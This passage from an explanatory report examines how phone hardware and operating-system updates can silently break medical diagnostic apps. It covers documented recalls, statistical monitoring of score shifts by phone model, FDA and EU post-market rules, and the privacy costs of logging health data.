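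The disagreement over rules is therefore partly about facts a company could measure, such as how many of its users already see a doctor and how users respond to a reassuring result. Labeling a product as wellness doesn't establish either fact. The current policy may even give the riskier products the most freedom, since a wearable can display a normal-looking blood pressure every day without review, while a feature that alerts users only when it detects a possible problem has to go through the FDA.

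Critics and supporters of the present system also disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices well. Congress has since ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, others consider the existing powers sufficient and note that the FDA can already exempt whole types of moderate-risk device from premarket review.

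## How would anyone notice that a new phone or update had broken a test?

A regulator reviews a test on the phones and software that exist at the time. Phone manufacturers then release new models and operating system versions every year, and any of them can change what the test receives from the camera or microphone.

### Why a fault can stay hidden

A melanoma that a skin app misses may not be diagnosed until years later, when few people would connect the mistake with a phone update.

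False alarms are discovered sooner, but they are common even when the test works as intended. In the worked example from the first section, only 8% of positive results are correct on the developer's own phone, and 4% on the phone that adds 0.5 to every score. A dermatologist who saw 25 people referred by the app would expect to find about two cancers with the first phone and one with the second, which is too small a difference to notice.

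The developer often knows less than the dermatologist, because the diagnosis goes into a medical record that the developer can't see. The developer may not know that the phone has changed, either. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors that send readings to a phone, tells customers that it doesn't know whether a new operating system affects its app until it has tested the app on that system. Dexcom can at least be sure that the new system won't make the readings inaccurate, because its own sensor takes them, whereas a cough or mole test relies on the phone's microphone or camera.

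### Documented cases

An early example comes from Faber Acoustical, which makes apps that measure sound levels. In *A caution regarding the iPad microphone with iOS 9.3+*, the company warned customers that an iOS update had changed the signal level from the built-in microphone and that only Apple could correct it. It later explained in *An update regarding the iPad microphone with iOS 9.3+* that Apple had changed the microphone's gain range. Several iOS versions also had a bug that restored the old range after a user plugged in and removed a headset microphone. Faber adjusted its apps to suit each version. Anyone with a calibrated sound meter can catch this kind of error, but there is no equivalent instrument for checking the score an app gives a cough.

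Updates can also improve a microphone for medical use. Some early iPhone software filtered out low frequencies, which limited the value of measurements below about 200 Hz, according to Acoustics Today (2017). In 2012, iOS 6 gave developers a "measurement mode" that turned off both this filter and automatic gain control. A cough model built on the older recordings would still have needed a new test, because its input had changed.

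Two recalls involve apps that estimate urine flow from the sound of urination. A weak flow can be a sign of an enlarged prostate. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ProudP* (2022) describes an app that underestimated flow when people used the iPhone's Live Listen feature, which sends sound from the phone's microphone to hearing aids or AirPods. The feature made the phone process the recording automatically. The error affected 41 of 1,260 users.

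FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Emano Flow* (2026) describes an app that recorded at 48,000 samples a second while its model expected 44,100. The mismatch lasted almost ten weeks, from 22 March to 29 May 2026. An error like this makes a 30-second recording seem to last almost 33 seconds and every frequency seem 8% lower. The app usually reported too much flow and volume. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change, which suggests that the fault arose in Emano's app and not in the phones. But a phone that changed its recording rate could cause the same error in any app that didn't check the rate.

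Wearables provide the best measurements of an update's effect. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) used records from 253 people to compare the week before each major software upgrade with the week after. Recorded exercise rose 13% after the upgrade from watchOS 7 to 8 and fell 9% after the upgrade from 8 to 9. There was no significant change between the two weeks before either upgrade. Active calories stayed the same after the upgrade to watchOS 8, so the update had probably changed what the watch counted as exercise.

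An 8% fall after the upgrade from watchOS 6 to 7 is less convincing, because people had recorded 10% more exercise in the week before the upgrade than in the previous week and may have been returning to normal. Changing to a new watch had no measurable effect, but too few people did so for the researchers to examine each model separately.

Even old measurements can change when they are exported again. A post by Beiwe, a platform for research with phone data, compares two exports of one person's Apple Watch heart rate variability, made seven months apart. The files covered the same 640 days and should have been identical, but the correlation between their daily values was only 0.67. The post attributes the difference to changes in the manufacturer's algorithms. The data came from only one person and passed through another company's export app.

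None of these cases involves a diagnosis from a photograph, but this is little reassurance, because a fault in photo diagnosis would be harder to notice than a wrong sound level.

### Monitoring without diagnoses

A developer can monitor some things without knowing who is ill. For each test, the app can log the phone model, the operating system and app versions, the score, the result, and whether the quality check rejected the recording. The developer then compares the data for each phone model and software version with its earlier data and with data from similar phones.

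In the worked example, where 1% of users have the disease, 10.8% of results are normally positive. That share rises to about 22% on the phone that adds 0.5 to every score and falls to about 4.5% on the phone that subtracts 0.5.

The share also varies by chance. With n tests, its standard error is √(0.108 × 0.892/n), or 3.1 percentage points for 100 tests. If the developer investigates any phone whose share is more than three standard errors from the normal 10.8%, the limits for 100 tests are 1.5% and 20.1%. The first phone's share of 22% is outside these limits, so 100 tests are usually enough to detect it.

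A share of 4.5% is still within the limits after 100 tests. The gap of 6.3 points equals three standard errors only after about 220 tests, and even then the phone would stay inside the limit by chance about half the time. Catching it with 80% probability takes about 300 tests. The fault that causes missed cases therefore takes longer to detect than the fault that causes false alarms.

The developer can learn more from the scores than from the positive or negative results. By the same standard, a shift of 0.5 in either direction would show up in the average score after about 40 tests. But the average would not reveal that a phone adds random noise, because noise spreads the scores without moving their average. The share of positives would rise to about 19% on the noisy phone from the first section, so the developer needs to track both the average score and the share of positives.

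These signals depend almost entirely on healthy people, who make up 99% of users. Suppose a phone's noise reduction removes the signs of cancer, so that people with the disease score like everyone else. The test would then catch only 10% of cancers, but the share of positive results would fall only from 10.8% to 10.0%, and detecting that drop would take about 13,500 tests.

Each kind of phone needs its own baseline rate of rejected recordings. In *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality*, Android phones produced more anomalous readings than iPhones on all three sensors examined. A high rejection rate may therefore be normal for a particular phone, but a sudden rise after an update deserves attention.

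Monitoring many phone models also produces false alarms. With a limit of three standard errors, chance alone puts a model outside it about once in 370 checks. Checking 206 models, the number used in Floodlight Open, every week would produce about 29 false alarms a year. A limit of two standard errors would produce almost 500.

Rare phones have the opposite problem. If an app handles 10,000 tests a month and a model accounts for 0.5% of them, collecting 220 tests from that model takes more than four months. The developer can group rare models by manufacturer, camera chip or operating system version, but a fault in a single model may then go unnoticed. ProudP's fault, which affected only 3% of users, would be hard to notice for a similar reason. If 3% of a phone's users had their scores lowered by 0.5, the share of positives would fall from 10.8% to 10.6%.

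### When the owners change

A change in who uses a phone can look like a fault. If a new model appeals to older people, who have more marks that resemble cancer, the share of positives will rise even if the camera is perfect. Higher prevalence alone is a less likely explanation for a large rise, because an accurate test would reach a 22% share of positives only if about 16% of the phone's users had the disease, instead of 1%.

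A change in users can also hide a fault. Suppose a health service lends the phone that subtracts 0.5 to people at high risk, 9.5% of whom have the disease. The share of positives would be 10.8%, the same as normal. But the test would miss about 207 cases in every 10,000 people, compared with 95 on a phone without the fault.

Adjusting for age and other known characteristics helps, but comparing people with themselves, as Sturrock and colleagues did, is better. After an update, the same person is still using the same phone, and people install updates on different dates, which makes an update's effect easier to separate from the season's. People in that study upgraded an average of 25 to 31 days after release, so the developer should use the version on each phone, not the release date. A new phone usually doesn't allow such a comparison unless the owner repeats the test on the old one.

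### Checks against the truth

A developer needs confirmed diagnoses to measure sensitivity in use. With 59 sick people, a fall from 90% to 78% equals three standard errors. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many means following up about 5,900 users of a single phone, while noticing the change in the share of positives takes only 220 tests. The two checks complement each other, because diagnoses would quickly expose the phone that removes the signs of cancer. Missing four of five confirmed cancers would be enough to raise the alarm.

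The follow-up has to include people with negative results, or it will overstate sensitivity, as the CaptureTumor trial may have done. Where a country has a cancer registry, the developer or health service could check which users later developed cancer and what result the app had given them. This would find missed cases without examining everyone, but possibly not until years after the update.

Doctors can review a sample of photographs much sooner, as dermatologists did for every SkinVision picture during its evaluation. But they see the picture after the phone has processed it, so if the phone has smoothed away the edge of a mole, the doctors may miss the cancer too.

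Tests that give a measurement are easier to check because every user, sick or healthy, can provide a comparison. If the differences between an app's blood pressure readings and a cuff's have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, 23 paired readings are enough to detect an average shift of 5 mmHg at three standard errors.

Developers can catch some faults before they affect patients by keeping a set of common phones for testing. After every update, they use each phone to photograph the same printed targets or record the same sounds, then run the recordings through the released app. One phone of each model stays on the old software as a control. Apple and Google release trial versions of major updates, so testing can begin before the public gets them. Google's rig for testing pulse apps could be used for these tests.

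Replaying a recording with a known flow would probably have exposed Emano's error on the day it began. This kind of bench test would have missed ProudP's error unless someone had thought to connect a hearing aid. Bench tests also can't cover every phone model, and a printed mole in steady light may not trigger the processing that a phone applies to real skin.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA treats an operating system as off-the-shelf software, general software whose development the device maker doesn't control. FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) states that the maker remains responsible for the device's safe and effective performance. It recommends validating the device for each version the maker allows and retesting the whole system after a change. Ideally, the device should check software versions when it starts and, if they are wrong, warn the operator and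 shut down safely.

These recommendations date from 1999 and suit a computer that a hospital does not change. The guidance advises warning users of some computers not to install other software, which is impractical on a phone. An app that shut down after every untested update would better protect users from unnoticed faults, but it would leave many of them without a test each autumn.

After release, US rules require a manufacturer to report a device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. Patients can report voluntarily. Such reporting works best for faults that people notice. In February 2025, the FDA warned that phones had failed to deliver alerts from glucose monitors and insulin pumps. The warning was based on reports from users who didn't receive or didn't hear alerts they expected, according to the American Hospital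 Association (2025).

Wrong readings generate few adverse event reports because they look like right ones. In June 2026, FDA's *TPLC*, a public record of reports and recalls for each type of device, listed one adverse event report for urine-flow meters, which concerned an incompatible accessory and the device's shape or size. The record goes back far enough to include ProudP's recall but contains no report of a wrong reading.

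Recall notices can also be slow to appear. In February 2023, Abbott told users of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose app that the app could lose its sensor signal on Android 13. It released a fix 18 days later. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2024), which covers 45,173 copies of the app, did not appear until January 2024.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires companies to systematically collect data on their devices after release. For devices in class IIa, the lowest class for software that informs diagnosis, they must update a safety report at least every two years. A phone can go through two major operating system versions in that time.

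In September 2025, the FDA asked how companies and clinics measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers mostly rely on retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The agency asked which measures and data sources people use, what prompts a closer look, how they respond when performance falls, and how they protect privacy. The request lists data inputs among the things that can change, but none of its questions mentions consumer phones. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the document is neither draft nor final guidance. For now, the FDA can require notice of malfunctions under an individual PCCP, as its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) explains.

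### Who could act

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Scores, results and rejections by phone | Correct the app, block a phone or version, warn users |
| Phone manufacturer | Changes to the camera, microphone and sensors | Reverse or document a change, offer less processed data |
| App store | Which app versions it distributes | Remove the app or limit it to certain phones |
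| Health service | Patients' later diagnoses | Compare diagnoses with results, stop recommending the app |
| Regulator | Reports and company files | Demand evidence, publicise a fault, order a product off the market |

The developer can usually act fastest. ProudP's maker released a corrected version and stopped the old one from working. The most drastic example is Church & Dwight's Easy Read app, which read First Response pregnancy tests and had 780,000 downloads. The app could misread the strip, and the company had marketed it without the required clearance. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Easy Read App* (2023), the company had the app removed from both major stores, and a contractor disabled the copies already on people's phones.

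A developer has fewer options when the fault is in the operating system. According to FDA records, after iOS 17.4 broke a nurse-call app, the app's maker told customers who hadn't installed the update to avoid it, but at first had no remedy for those who had. Apple could have reversed the change, but it had no duty to do so.

Users can only partly protect themselves. FDA (2025) advised people with diabetes devices to turn off automatic updates until the maker confirms that its app works with the new version, and to check their alerts monthly. Delaying updates also delays security fixes, and SmartSpectra's clearance requires the latest security patches. A monthly check also would not help someone whose skin app had begun to miss cancers, because there is no alert to test.

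### The privacy cost of logging

All this monitoring requires health data to leave the phone. A score, a phone model and a date may be enough to identify someone who owns a rare phone in a small town. Photographs and voice recordings reveal far more, but they are the most useful to keep. Emano was able to send clinics corrected reports for the affected period, presumably because it had stored the original recordings. An app that works entirely offline, like the Brazilian one for leishmaniasis, protects its users' privacy better but gives the developer nothing to monitor unless it later uploads a summary.

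Privacy protections can also reduce measurement quality. Because motion data can reveal sensitive information, Google limits how often apps built for Android 12 or later can read certain motion sensors, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*.

One compromise is for the app to add random errors to the results it reports. Suppose it sends the true result half the time and the outcome of a coin toss the other half. The developer can't be sure of any one person's result but can still estimate the share of positives on each phone. Normally, 30.4% of reported results would be positive, compared with 27.2% on the phone that subtracts 0.5. Detecting that difference at three standard errors takes about 1,900 tests, compared with 220 without the random errors, so people with less common phones could wait months longer for a warning.
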